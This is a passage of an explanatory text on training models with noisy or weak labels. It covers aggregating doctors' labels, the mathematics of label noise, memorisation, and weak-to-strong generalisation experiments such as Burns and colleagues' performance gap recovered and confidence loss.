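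This may be why the algorithm helped the panel of nine AI judges so little. Kohli found that it lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the first dataset. At best, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed about a tenth of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved. Weighting the judges by their actual accuracy hardly helped either.

### A separate output for each doctor

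Combining labels before training discards the record of who gave which label. Guan and colleagues kept that record and combined the doctors' opinions inside the network. They trained it on 126,522 retinal photographs, each graded by at least one of 54 ophthalmologists and trainees, though most doctors had graded only a small part of the collection. The network had one shared body for analysing the photograph and 31 separate outputs. Thirty of these each learned to predict the grades of one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last covered everyone else. For a new photograph, the network predicts the grade each doctor would give and averages the predictions.

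Guan and colleagues then learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor. For every training image, they combined the predictions for the doctors who had *not* graded it, compared the result with the grades from those who had, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. This gives more weight to simulated doctors that are accurate and to those whose mistakes differ from the others'.

They tested the networks on 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had graded, settling any disagreement by discussion. These are the shares of wrong grades on the five-grade scale, averaged over ten training runs:

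| What the network learned from | Error |
|---|---|
| The average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Labels from a later relative of Dawid and Skene's algorithm | 23.74% |
| Separate outputs, averaged equally | 21.86% |
| Separate outputs, with an added model of label errors | 22.76% |
| Separate outputs, one learned weight per doctor | 20.58% |
| Separate outputs, weights that vary with the image | 20.63% |
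| The same, with fewer adjustable numbers | 20.83% |

The best version removed about one error in seven. Most of that gain came from modelling the doctors separately, and the rest from weighting them. Letting the weights depend on the image added nothing, perhaps because these doctors' strengths were too similar. Re-estimating the labels before training barely helped, probably because each image had grades from only a few doctors.

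The gain was much smaller on a validation set graded by ophthalmologists and trainees instead of the specialist panel, with error falling from 9.71% to 9.35%. The two sets also contained different mixes of disease, so it is hard to say how much of the larger gain reflects better agreement with the truth. The experiment doesn't show that the network graded more accurately than the doctors, since it compares only different ways of using their grades. The learned weights also can't remove a mistake that nearly all the doctors make, because the network learns those weights with the same doctors' grades as its target.

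### Several labels per case, or more cases

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could label 10,000 cases three times each or 30,000 cases once. Labelling each case three times gives more accurate labels, but labelling each case once gives the model more cases to learn from. The model can also average out some of the labelling errors across similar cases, as Guan and colleagues found with deliberately mislabelled digits.

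*To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) studied this choice with simulated labellers who were equally accurate and made independent errors, and found that it depends on three things.

Whether it is better to label the same examples repeatedly or to label new ones depends partly on how flexible the model is. Suppose a model must learn that people over 65 count as senior citizens, and some of its examples are mislabelled. If it can only choose a single cut-off age, a few wrong labels hardly move the cut-off, and extra people near 65 help to place it. A model that can draw any number of boundaries may learn a separate rule for each wrong label, so it needs cleaner labels. On 12 real datasets with simulated labellers who were right 55% of the time, repeated labelling did better than labelling new examples on the five with at least 100 features, where even a simple model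 has many numbers to adjust.

Repeated labelling helps most when labellers are moderately accurate. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority vote of three labellers raises accuracy from 75% to 84%, but only from 55% to 57%. Labellers who are nearly always right leave few errors to correct.

The remaining factor is how many labels can be collected. When there are few, a model can't separate the pattern from the noise, so the cleaner labels that come from repeated labelling help. As the number grows, the noise averages out and labelling new cases becomes more useful. In one simulation with a fairly flexible model, labelling each case once became better than repeated labelling at about 60,000 labels when labellers were right 75% of the time, and at about 4,000 when they were right 55% of the time.

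These simulations gave every labeller the same accuracy, but real labellers differ. This seems to favour repeated labelling, because Dawid and Skene's algorithm needs overlapping labels to distinguish accurate labellers from inaccurate ones. With one label per case, every label matches the majority by default, so the algorithm estimates that every labeller is perfectly accurate.

When no two judges label the same case, their answers can't be compared directly. In *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) compare each judge's answers with a model's predictions instead. They train the model on the raw labels, use the comparison to estimate a confusion table for each judge, then reweight the labels and train again. A judge who guesses at random will disagree with the model far more often than a careful one.

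For questions with two possible answers and equally accurate labellers, Khetan and colleagues derived an upper limit on the trained model's error. If labellers are right at least 82.5% of the time, this limit is lowest with one label per case. The result assumes many labels in total, many from each person, and a model capable of learning the task. Because it compares upper limits rather than actual errors, one label per case can also do better when labellers are less accurate than that. This happened in a simulation where only about a fifth of labellers knew the answers and the rest guessed. With the standard algorithm, however, five labels per case did better than one on the same task.

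Labeling more photographs once each also worked better than labeling fewer photographs several times when the total number of labels was fixed and real crowd workers had marked the objects. When Khetan and colleagues used all of the roughly nine sets of labels per photograph, a model trained on the majority vote scored 0.433 out of a possible 1. Dawid and Skene's algorithm raised the score to 0.447, and Khetan and colleagues' own method raised it to 0.451, while training on the dataset's final, corrected labels gave 0.512. Better weighting therefore recovered less than a quarter of the score lost to the workers' errors.

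Labelling more cases once each tends to be better when new cases are cheap, labels are plentiful, and labellers are either fairly accurate or identifiable, so that a method like this can weight their labels. Repeated labelling makes more sense when the budget is small or the model is very flexible, and for test sets, where a wrong label directly distorts the score. Neither strategy corrects a mistake that most labellers share.

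## How training on noisy labels recovers the most common answer

A model fitted to labels learns how often supervisors give each label to cases that the model treats as alike. If it then answers with the likeliest label, it gives the supervisors' most common answer for cases of that kind. Correct labels on similar photographs therefore outweigh a mistake on any one of them, even when each photograph has only one label. Khetan and colleagues got better results by labeling each photograph once than by collecting the same number of labels on fewer photographs.

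### How similar cases vote together

Suppose a careless doctor, who gives the wrong answer on a random 20% of scans, labels 1,000 scans of one kind of tumour, once each. About 800 scans get the label "tumour" and 200 get "healthy". A model that finds no relevant difference between these scans must give all of them the same probability p of having the label "tumour". The usual training method charges the model a penalty of −log p for each scan labelled "tumour" and −log(1−p) for each scan labelled "healthy", so the average penalty is

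−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1−p)

With natural logarithms, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.93 when the model gives "tumour" a probability of p = 0.99, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 0.50 at p = 0.8, its minimum, so the model does best by matching the frequency of the labels. If it then chooses the more likely label, it answers "tumour" on all 1,000 scans and is right every time, although the doctor was right on only 800.

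Each training example slightly changes a neural network's weights, which also changes its predictions on other cases with similar features. The network therefore combines the labels of similar cases without first sorting them into groups. When those labels conflict, they push the prediction in different directions, and the more common label has the greater total effect.

This goes wrong if the model can't distinguish cases that have different right answers. Suppose 700 of the scans show tumours, 300 show harmless shadows, and they all look the same to the model. The same doctor will label about 62% of them "tumour" (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so the model answers "tumour" every time and is right on 70%. The doctor, who can usually tell them apart, is right on 80%. Voting removes the supervisor's random errors, but not the errors the model makes because it misses a distinction the supervisor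 can see.

### The formula for two possible answers

Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the chance that the supervisor gives the wrong label, and suppose it is the same for every case. A case x can get the label 1 in two ways: the truth is 1 and the supervisor is right, or the truth is 0 and the supervisor is wrong. So

P(label = 1 | x) = (1−η)·P(truth = 1 | x) + η·P(truth = 0 | x)

and because the two probabilities of the truth add up to 1, this simplifies to

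P(label = 1 | x) = (1−2η)·P(truth = 1 | x) + η

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label = 1 | x) − ½ = (1−2η)·[P(truth = 1 | x) − ½]

Random errors move every probability towards one half, but never past it if the error rate η is below one half. With η = 0.2, a 90% chance that the truth is 1 becomes a 74% chance that the label is 1, and a 30% chance becomes 38%, so the more likely answer stays the same in both cases. At η = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the more likely label is the wrong one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to a 1992 paper by Lugosi on learning from an unreliable teacher.

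The two kinds of mistake may not be equally common. The eye doctors in Krause and colleagues' study missed about a quarter of the diseased eyes but raised a false alarm on at most 2.5% of the others. Even if those errors fell at random within each group, the label "diseased" would be more likely than "healthy" only for pictures where the true chance of disease was above about 66%. A model trained on such labels would miss some of the doubtful cases but would be no less accurate on pictures that leave no doubt.

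The same algebra works for whole models. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the rate at which a model disagrees with randomly corrupted labels:

disagreement = η + (1−2η) × true error rate

With η = 0.2, a perfect model disagrees with 20% of the labels, a model that is wrong on 5% of cases disagrees with 23%, and one that is wrong on 10% disagrees with 26%. The order is the same as with correct labels, so a training method that looks for the least disagreement is still looking for the most accurate model. (A developer who scored the perfect model against these labels would think that it was right only 80% of the time.)

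The price is more data. Errors in the labels shrink the difference between a better and a worse model by the factor 1−2η, and chance variation in a sample shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. So the number of examples has to grow as 1/(1−2η)²:

| Wrong labels | Remaining difference between models | Examples needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 |
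| 30% | 40% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 |
| 49% | 2% | 2,500 |

Diochnos presents a theorem by Angluin and Laird from 1988 that makes this exact. If the true rule is one of N candidate rules, then

2·ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1−2η)²]

examples are enough for the rule that best fits the labels to have a true error rate below ε, except with probability δ. For a million candidate rules, an error rate of 5% and a 5% risk of failure, that comes to about 39,000 examples when 20% of the labels are wrong and 350,000 when 40% are. These numbers are guarantees for the worst case, and real tasks often need far fewer.

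### Labels that are mostly wrong

When there are more than two possible answers, the right label, like the right verdict of a panel, can win with less than half of the votes. Priebe and colleagues extend the formula to K answers. If every wrong answer is equally likely, then

P(label = k | x) = η/(K−1) + [1 − ηK/(K−1)]·P(truth = k | x)

The part in square brackets is positive as long as η is below (K−1)/K, which is 50% for two answers and 90% for ten.

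Guan and colleagues showed how far this goes with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits whose correct labels are known. They changed each training label to one of the nine wrong digits with a fixed probability. They did this only once, before training, so the network could not average out the errors by meeting the same picture again with a different label. Then they trained a small network and tested it on 10,000 correctly labelled digits:

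| Wrong training labels | Network's error on the test digits |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

A network trained on digits that its supervisor mislabeled 80% of the time was still right more than 90% of the time. The right digit gets 20% of the labels, while the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other digits, which get about 8.9% each. Among 1,000 threes that the network treats as alike, about 200 are labeled 3 and about 89 are labeled 8. But among only 20 similar threes, the expected counts are four and about two, so chance will often put a wrong digit ahead. One would therefore expect most of the remaining errors to be on unusual handwriting.

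So this network far exceeded its supervisor but still fell well short of the same network trained on correct labels. The real shortfall is a little larger than the table shows, because Guan and colleagues tuned the training settings for the case with 80% wrong labels. They estimated the effect of the wrong labels with *mutual information*, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the truth. For ten equally common digits, a correct label supplies ln 10, or about 2.3 units, and a label that is wrong 80% of the time supplies 0.044. By that measure, 60,000 of these noisy labels are worth 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, the network needed about 1,000 correct labels to do equally well. By the same formula, 60,000 labels that are half wrong are worth about 13,000 correct ones, which helps explain why the error rate rose so little in that case.

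In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed and added random ones. With 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one, only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with about 10 from pure guessing. Their best network still recognised 91% of the test digits, while the simplest, which had no hidden layers, recognised about 40%. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, a deep network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

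Their results also fit the predicted increase in the number of labels needed. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, or 22,000 labels in all. It needed 10,000 correct labels when each came with fifty random ones, or 510,000 in all. Between the two cases, the right digit's lead over each wrong digit fell from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51. If the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, that drop should increase it about 21-fold, which is close to the 23-fold increase observed.

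Wrong labels do more harm when they favour one particular answer. Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong label increasingly common for each digit. Accuracy hardly changed until that label was almost as common as the right one, and then it fell. Priebe and colleagues changed labels only to the next digit up, so a mislabelled 3 always became a 4. Their networks coped with error rates only up to about 50%, because all the errors went to a single wrong answer. The overall error rate therefore matters less than whether any one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

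Tasks with two answers have no room for errors to scatter. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested this on restaurant and shop reviews, which language models had to classify as positive or negative after fine-tuning on labels that the experimenters had partly flipped. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports these accuracies:

| Flipped labels | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | Llama-2 (7 billion) |
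|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

With up to 30% of the labels flipped, every model was far more accurate than its labels. At 40%, Qwen2 was slightly less accurate than its labels, which were 60% accurate. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with correct labels, most likely by chance, so any single score here is weak evidence. The models were also pretrained on a great deal of text, so voting may not account for the whole improvement.

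The same study corrupted translations by replacing some with unrelated sentences, which have little in common with one another. With 40% replaced, Llama-2's score fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. But random wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions did much more damage, lowering Qwen2's score from 68.0 to 49.7, so scattered errors are not always harmless in practice.

### When the network memorises the mistakes

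Training recovers the most common answer only if the model treats many examples alike, so that their labels act as votes on the same answer. A large network has enough adjustable numbers to treat every training example separately, and then each example's own label is the only vote. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) cites research from 2017 in which deep networks learned to reproduce completely random labels. A network that reproduces every training label has *memorised* the wrong ones along with the right ones.

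Networks usually memorise wrong labels late in training, and *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) explains why. Each example pushes the network towards its label, in proportion to the gap between that label and the network's current prediction. If 80 of 100 similar tumour scans are labelled correctly, and the network starts by giving each a 50% chance of being a tumour, the correct labels push with a total force of 80 × 0.5 = 40 and the wrong ones with 20 × 0.5 = 10. The network therefore moves towards the right answer, even on the 20 mislabelled scans.

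When the prediction reaches 80%, the 80 correct labels and the 20 wrong ones pull on it equally, because 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8 both equal 16. A model that cannot tell the scans apart stops there. A large network can fit the labels more closely by using accidental details, such as a scratch on one image, to predict that image's label separately. Each wrong label now pulls four times as hard as each correct one, and the network learns these exceptions one at a time. It may then get a new scan wrong if that scan shares one of the accidental details.

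Developers can therefore stop training early. They set aside some labelled examples, test the network on them during training, and keep the version that did best. These labels can contain random errors too. Diochnos's formula shows that such errors don't change how the versions rank, although developers need more examples to see the ranking.

Networks sometimes memorise wrong labels before they learn the correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic problems, computing each update from the whole training set instead of from small batches. These networks memorised the wrong answers sooner than they learned the right ones, and a small network trained the same way on handwritten digits showed a similar order early on. In such cases, stopping training early could leave a network that has memorised the mistakes but not learned the rule.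 *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) also found that networks memorise human mistakes more easily than random ones, because people tend to mislabel misleading pictures.

Memorisation is not always harmful either. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. A network can learn the cars' labels only by memorising them, so the share it reproduces shows how much it has memorised. As expected, smaller and shallower networks became worse at telling new cats from new dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks performed best after memorising every car, and stopping training early made almost no difference. The results were similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

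For a simpler type of model, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derived when this happens. Such a model uses part of its flexibility to learn the rule that the examples share and part to fit individual exceptions. Depending on the balance between the two, accuracy either peaks early and then declines, or improves until the end of training but never gets as high as it could. At the boundary between these cases, the model that has fitted every label, including the random ones, is more accurate than any model of this type stopped earlier. They do not know how deep networks arrive at a similar balance. Still, their experiment weakens the common advice to always stop training early when labels are noisy, at least for large networks that classify images.

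### Imitating a whole way of playing

So far, the model has always picked the most likely label. Models that write text or play games often choose each word or move at random instead, according to the probabilities they have learned, which reproduces the supervisors' mistakes. A model that has learned exactly how often the careless doctor gives each label, and samples its answers this way, says "tumour" on 80% of the tumour scans and "healthy" on the rest. It is right 80% of the time, the same as the doctor.

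Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that imitates several experts exactly likewise scores only their average. If the experts all label each kind of case equally often, the model gives each answer with the average of their probabilities. Its expected score on a case is the sum of each answer's score multiplied by its probability, so averaging the probabilities averages the scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can learn any pattern, so neither more data nor a bigger network would raise the score above that average.

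Developers can change how the model chooses its answers with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. Its usual form replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answers, and close to 0 the model nearly always gives the likeliest one.

Suppose two chess players, Anna and Boris, face the same position, and each plays the right move 40% of the time. Otherwise, Anna plays a move that loses her queen, and Boris plays one that loses a rook. A model trained equally on both gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the right move 40% of the time, as the players do. This rises to 47% at a temperature of 0.5, 90% at 0.1, and practically 100% near 0. Each player blunders more often than not, but because their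 blunders differ, the right move is the most common overall. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote. They proved that the model can beat the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most likely answer.

They tested this with chess models trained on games from Lichess, a chess website. The models were 50-million-parameter transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. It then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

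The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but their advantage over those players disappeared at higher temperatures. Nearly every position after about the fifteenth move is unique in such a collection of games, so the votes must have come mostly from similar rather than identical positions.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of moves. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players and compared its moves at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have drawn at a temperature of 1. Stockfish estimated that the lower temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was over five points. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time instead of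 22.6%. This pattern matches how weak players tend to lose. They play reasonably for a long time and then make one serious blunder, which other players seldom make in the same position.

Zhang and colleagues think that the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them because those players' mistakes were too similar. In positions that had come up more than 100 times, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes additional random errors, but a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in knowledge as well as in random errors. Choosing the most common move among players rated 1500 can't correct mistakes that come from knowledge they all lack.

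That is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it. The measure of variety also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. And two models with quite different sources reached about the same rating, so 1500 might be the highest rating a network of this size could reach without the board as input.

A smaller simulation by Zhang and colleagues supports the role of variety more directly. They took a simple rule that sorts points into ten classes and gave each of five artificial experts a slightly distorted copy of it. They then trained a model on 10,000 examples, each labelled by one expert chosen at random. At low temperature, the model beat the best expert when the distortions were large enough to make the experts differ. Each expert was perfectly consistent, so a model of only one would have learned that expert's mistakes, as the equations fitted to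 single psychologists did. With five experts, the other four could outvote one expert's systematic errors. A model can therefore exceed supervisors who make systematic errors, as long as those errors differ enough between supervisors.

According to Zhang and colleagues, removing errors lets a model play the best moves its sources knew more often than those sources did, but this isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

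### Three ways to gain from many experts

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model trained on many people's answers can outperform each of them. The first is voting, which they call *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model follows whichever expert knows the subject. In *skill generalisation*, it combines different experts' facts into an answer that none of them knows.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three in an invented world. They took a network of real facts linking people, places and other things, and replaced the names with fictional ones so a language model could not have learned the facts in pretraining. Then they simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs, and wrote short paragraphs in each expert's name. They fine-tuned a language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete sentences about the invented world.

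In the denoising experiment, each expert received a random selection of true facts, with false ones filling the gaps. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts, as the proof about imitation predicts. Denoising works here for the same reason as with the digits. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 are spread over many false answers. With only a few experts, a false answer can easily tie with the true one or beat it, so the gain is smaller.

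The limit on exact imitation assumes that every expert is heard equally often on every subject, and selection avoids the limit by dropping that assumption. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 30% of the time about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. Each scores 60% on a test that covers both subjects equally. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text exactly is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time on both subjects. It beats both experts' overall scores without lowering the temperature. The model would score 60% if they wrote equally about both subjects, and 36% if each wrote 90% of the text on the other's subject.

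Abreu and colleagues put this into a condition for two experts, A and B. If a model that imitates them exactly is to beat them both, the average over all questions of

(A's score − B's score) × (A's share of the text − B's share of the text)

must be above zero. People have to write more, on the whole, about what they know better. In the experiment, the simulated experts knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, grouped by subject. With enough experts who wrote mostly about their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it fell as the experts strayed into other subjects. Human writing probably meets this condition for cryptography, since few other people write about it at all. It is much less obvious for subjects like diet, on which everyone has something to say.

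Generalisation was the hardest test. Its questions joined two facts known by different experts. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of a company's founder, where one expert knew who the founder was and another knew where that person was born. The experts made no mistakes in this test. Abreu and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model, with a billion parameters, on the single facts and on 80,000 examples of joined facts in which the same expert knew both halves. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of the questions that joined facts from different experts. Guessing from which names tend to occur together would get 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

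Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. Once it has written the founder's name, it only needs a single fact that one of the experts knows, so the problem becomes one of selection. The model had already learned the facts needed to answer nearly all of these questions, but how many it answered correctly depended on how it was allowed to answer. Abreu and colleagues do not cover what they call skill discovery, in which a model would find out something that none of its sources knew even in part.

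## Experiments in which weak models supervise strong ones

Abreu and colleagues invented a world so that their language model could know nothing about it beyond what the simulated experts wrote. By contrast, most models that developers fine-tune already know a good deal about the task from pretraining, sometimes more than the supervisor does. The labels may only need to bring out that knowledge, which researchers call *elicitation*. Burns and colleagues published the founding experiments on this in December 2023. The models they used are now several generations old, but later researchers still use their experimental design and their measure.

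### A small model in place of a person

Burns and colleagues were worried about future models that outperform people. Raters can supervise a chatbot because they can usually tell a good reply from a bad one. If a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, they could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user asked or was safe to run, and many more of their labels would be wrong. Nobody could test this directly in 2023 because no model was that far ahead of people, and even if one had been, nobody would have had the correct answers to score it against.

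So they moved the whole problem down a level. A small model stands in for the human and a large one for the superhuman model, on tasks that people have already solved. The experimenters can then hide the correct answers from the student and still use them for scoring. Nobody has to recruit human labellers, and anyone can repeat the experiment with another pair of models. It has three steps:

1. *The weak supervisor.* Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for one half of the training cases, then have it label the other half.
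2. *The strong student.* Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. *The strong ceiling.* Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate how well it could do under a perfect supervisor.

The experimenters then score all three on new cases and calculate the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

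If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling 90%, the student has closed 8 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.4. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. An unreliable model can have a high PGR. For example, a student that scores 59%, with a supervisor at 55% and a ceiling at 60%, has a PGR of 0.8 but is wrong in 41% of cases.

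### Results on language, chess and preferences

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest, which performed roughly as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

The first set of tasks was 22 language datasets on subjects such as common sense, science, ethics and the mood of a text. Burns and colleagues turned them all into two-answer questions, with each answer correct half the time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. The median PGR was above 0.2 even when a very weak supervisor taught a far larger student, and it rose with the size of either model. For the largest students it was often above 0.5.

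Students have also outperformed weaker supervisors in experiments with other models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to label training data for Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other four, every model was nearly perfect, so there was no meaningful difference to measure.

Results on chess were more mixed. The models saw the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to give the best next move. PGRs could exceed 0.4 when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. But for any one supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew, and with the smallest supervisors it was close to zero.

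GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by fairly strong players (rated 1800 or higher), so the large models could already solve some puzzles before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues found that large students with very weak supervisors sometimes performed worse after fine-tuning than before. PGR doesn't capture this loss. It measures the student's progress from the supervisor's score, not from the student's own starting score, so a student could score well above its supervisor and still have lost some of its skill.

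The decline with size may not hold for chess in general. In *Trust Functions*, which proposes a way to select weak labels, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) also trained students on unselected labels for comparison. A small Qwen3 model that solved 6.9% of chess puzzles supervised four larger ones, which then solved 22.1%, 27.0%, 33.7% and 38.1%, in order of size. With correct labels, the same four solved 23.0%, 36.3%, 37.0% and 39.9%. That gives PGRs of 0.94, 0.68, 0.89 and 0.95, which do not fall steadily with size. In another family, OLMo2, the two largest students had PGRs of only 0.35 and 0.38. Every model scored zero in this set-up before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from learning to give a move in the required form.

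The third task was reward modelling, for which Burns and colleagues used human comparisons of chatbot replies that OpenAI had collected for training ChatGPT's reward models. Here the students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Even when student and supervisor were fairly close in size, the PGR almost never exceeded 0.2.

This result is the most worrying of the three because reward modelling is the only one of these tasks that is also a step in training chatbots on human preferences. The chatbot learns to satisfy the reward model, including whatever that model has copied from its supervisors. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human preferences, as developers then practised it, would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

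The "correct" answers in this task are human raters' choices, and raters often disagree. This disagreement alone does not explain the low PGR. If raters make random errors when judging the test cases, those errors shrink both differences in the PGR formula by the same factor, which cancels out.

Later results on preferences are also modest. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a small Qwen1.5 model to supervise Qwen3-4B. Before they handed the problem to AI agents, two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a set of chat preferences, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Most of the methods also reached only about 0.2 on checking mathematics solutions and checking code. The team had deliberately made its datasets hard to solve by memory or shortcuts, which may explain why its results were so much lower than EleutherAI's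 would suggest.

Burns and colleagues found one method that helped with preferences, which was to first train the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which reply the raters had preferred. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. They think the extra training made the qualities raters care about more prominent in the model's internal workings. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned directly from those.

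### Rewarding the student for its own answers

Fine-tuning on weak labels penalises the student whenever it disagrees with the supervisor, including when the student is right. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss. Let s be the probability that the student gives to "yes", w the probability that the supervisor gives to it, and ŝ the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. Then

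loss = (1−α)·CE(s, w) + α·CE(s, ŝ)

CE is cross-entropy, the same penalty as for the careless doctor's tumour labels, except that the target y can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

CE(s, y) = −y·log s − (1−y)·log(1−s)

The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Because the penalty is linear in the target, the two terms together are equivalent to training on a single mixed target:

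target = (1−α)·w + α·ŝ

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, and so towards "no". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still answers "yes".

Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Once α reaches 0.5, the mixed target is always on the same side of one half as the student's rounded answer, whatever the supervisor's label. A weak label can still lower the student's confidence, but it can no longer move the student to the opposite answer on that case. So the supervisor has most of its influence early in training, while the student is still learning the task.

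The danger is that the student becomes surer of its mistakes too. It might also drift into answering "yes" to everything. To prevent that drift, Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for rounding so that half of each batch of examples counted as "yes". This relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are "yes", and it is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which excludes choosing a chess move.

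On the language tasks, the confidence loss helped greatly when the student was much larger than the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 under plain fine-tuning to nearly 0.8. GPT-4, supervised by a model comparable to GPT-2, then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The methods were tuned on smaller models, with GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks held out until later, so the gain is unlikely to come from tuning alone. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

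Other researchers have had less success with the confidence loss. EleutherAI found it better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimated that its two models were in the size range where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect, so the two results barely conflict. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the original results. It tested students on classifying texts that differed from their training texts. Plain fine-tuning gave PGRs of 0.11 for a pair of Llama models and 0.30 for a pair of Qwen models, and the confidence loss lowered these to 0.005 and 0.18. A student's confidence is probably a poorer guide on unfamiliar material. But the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only about four points in both pairs, so small differences in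 accuracy make large differences in PGR.

### Climbing in small steps

In chess, students recovered much of a small gap and little of a large one. That suggests going up in stages, with a small model labeling puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh puzzles for the next size up, and so on. Burns and colleagues call this *bootstrapping*, a different sense of the word from the psychologists' and the statisticians'. Some alignment researchers had already proposed that people should first align a model slightly more capable than themselves and then use it to help align the next.

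Bootstrapping through two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student clearly improved the chess results, especially for the largest students. Accuracy had levelled off as students grew under plain fine-tuning, but it kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This fits the reason for trying it, since a smaller gap between supervisor and student had not led to a higher PGR on those tasks.

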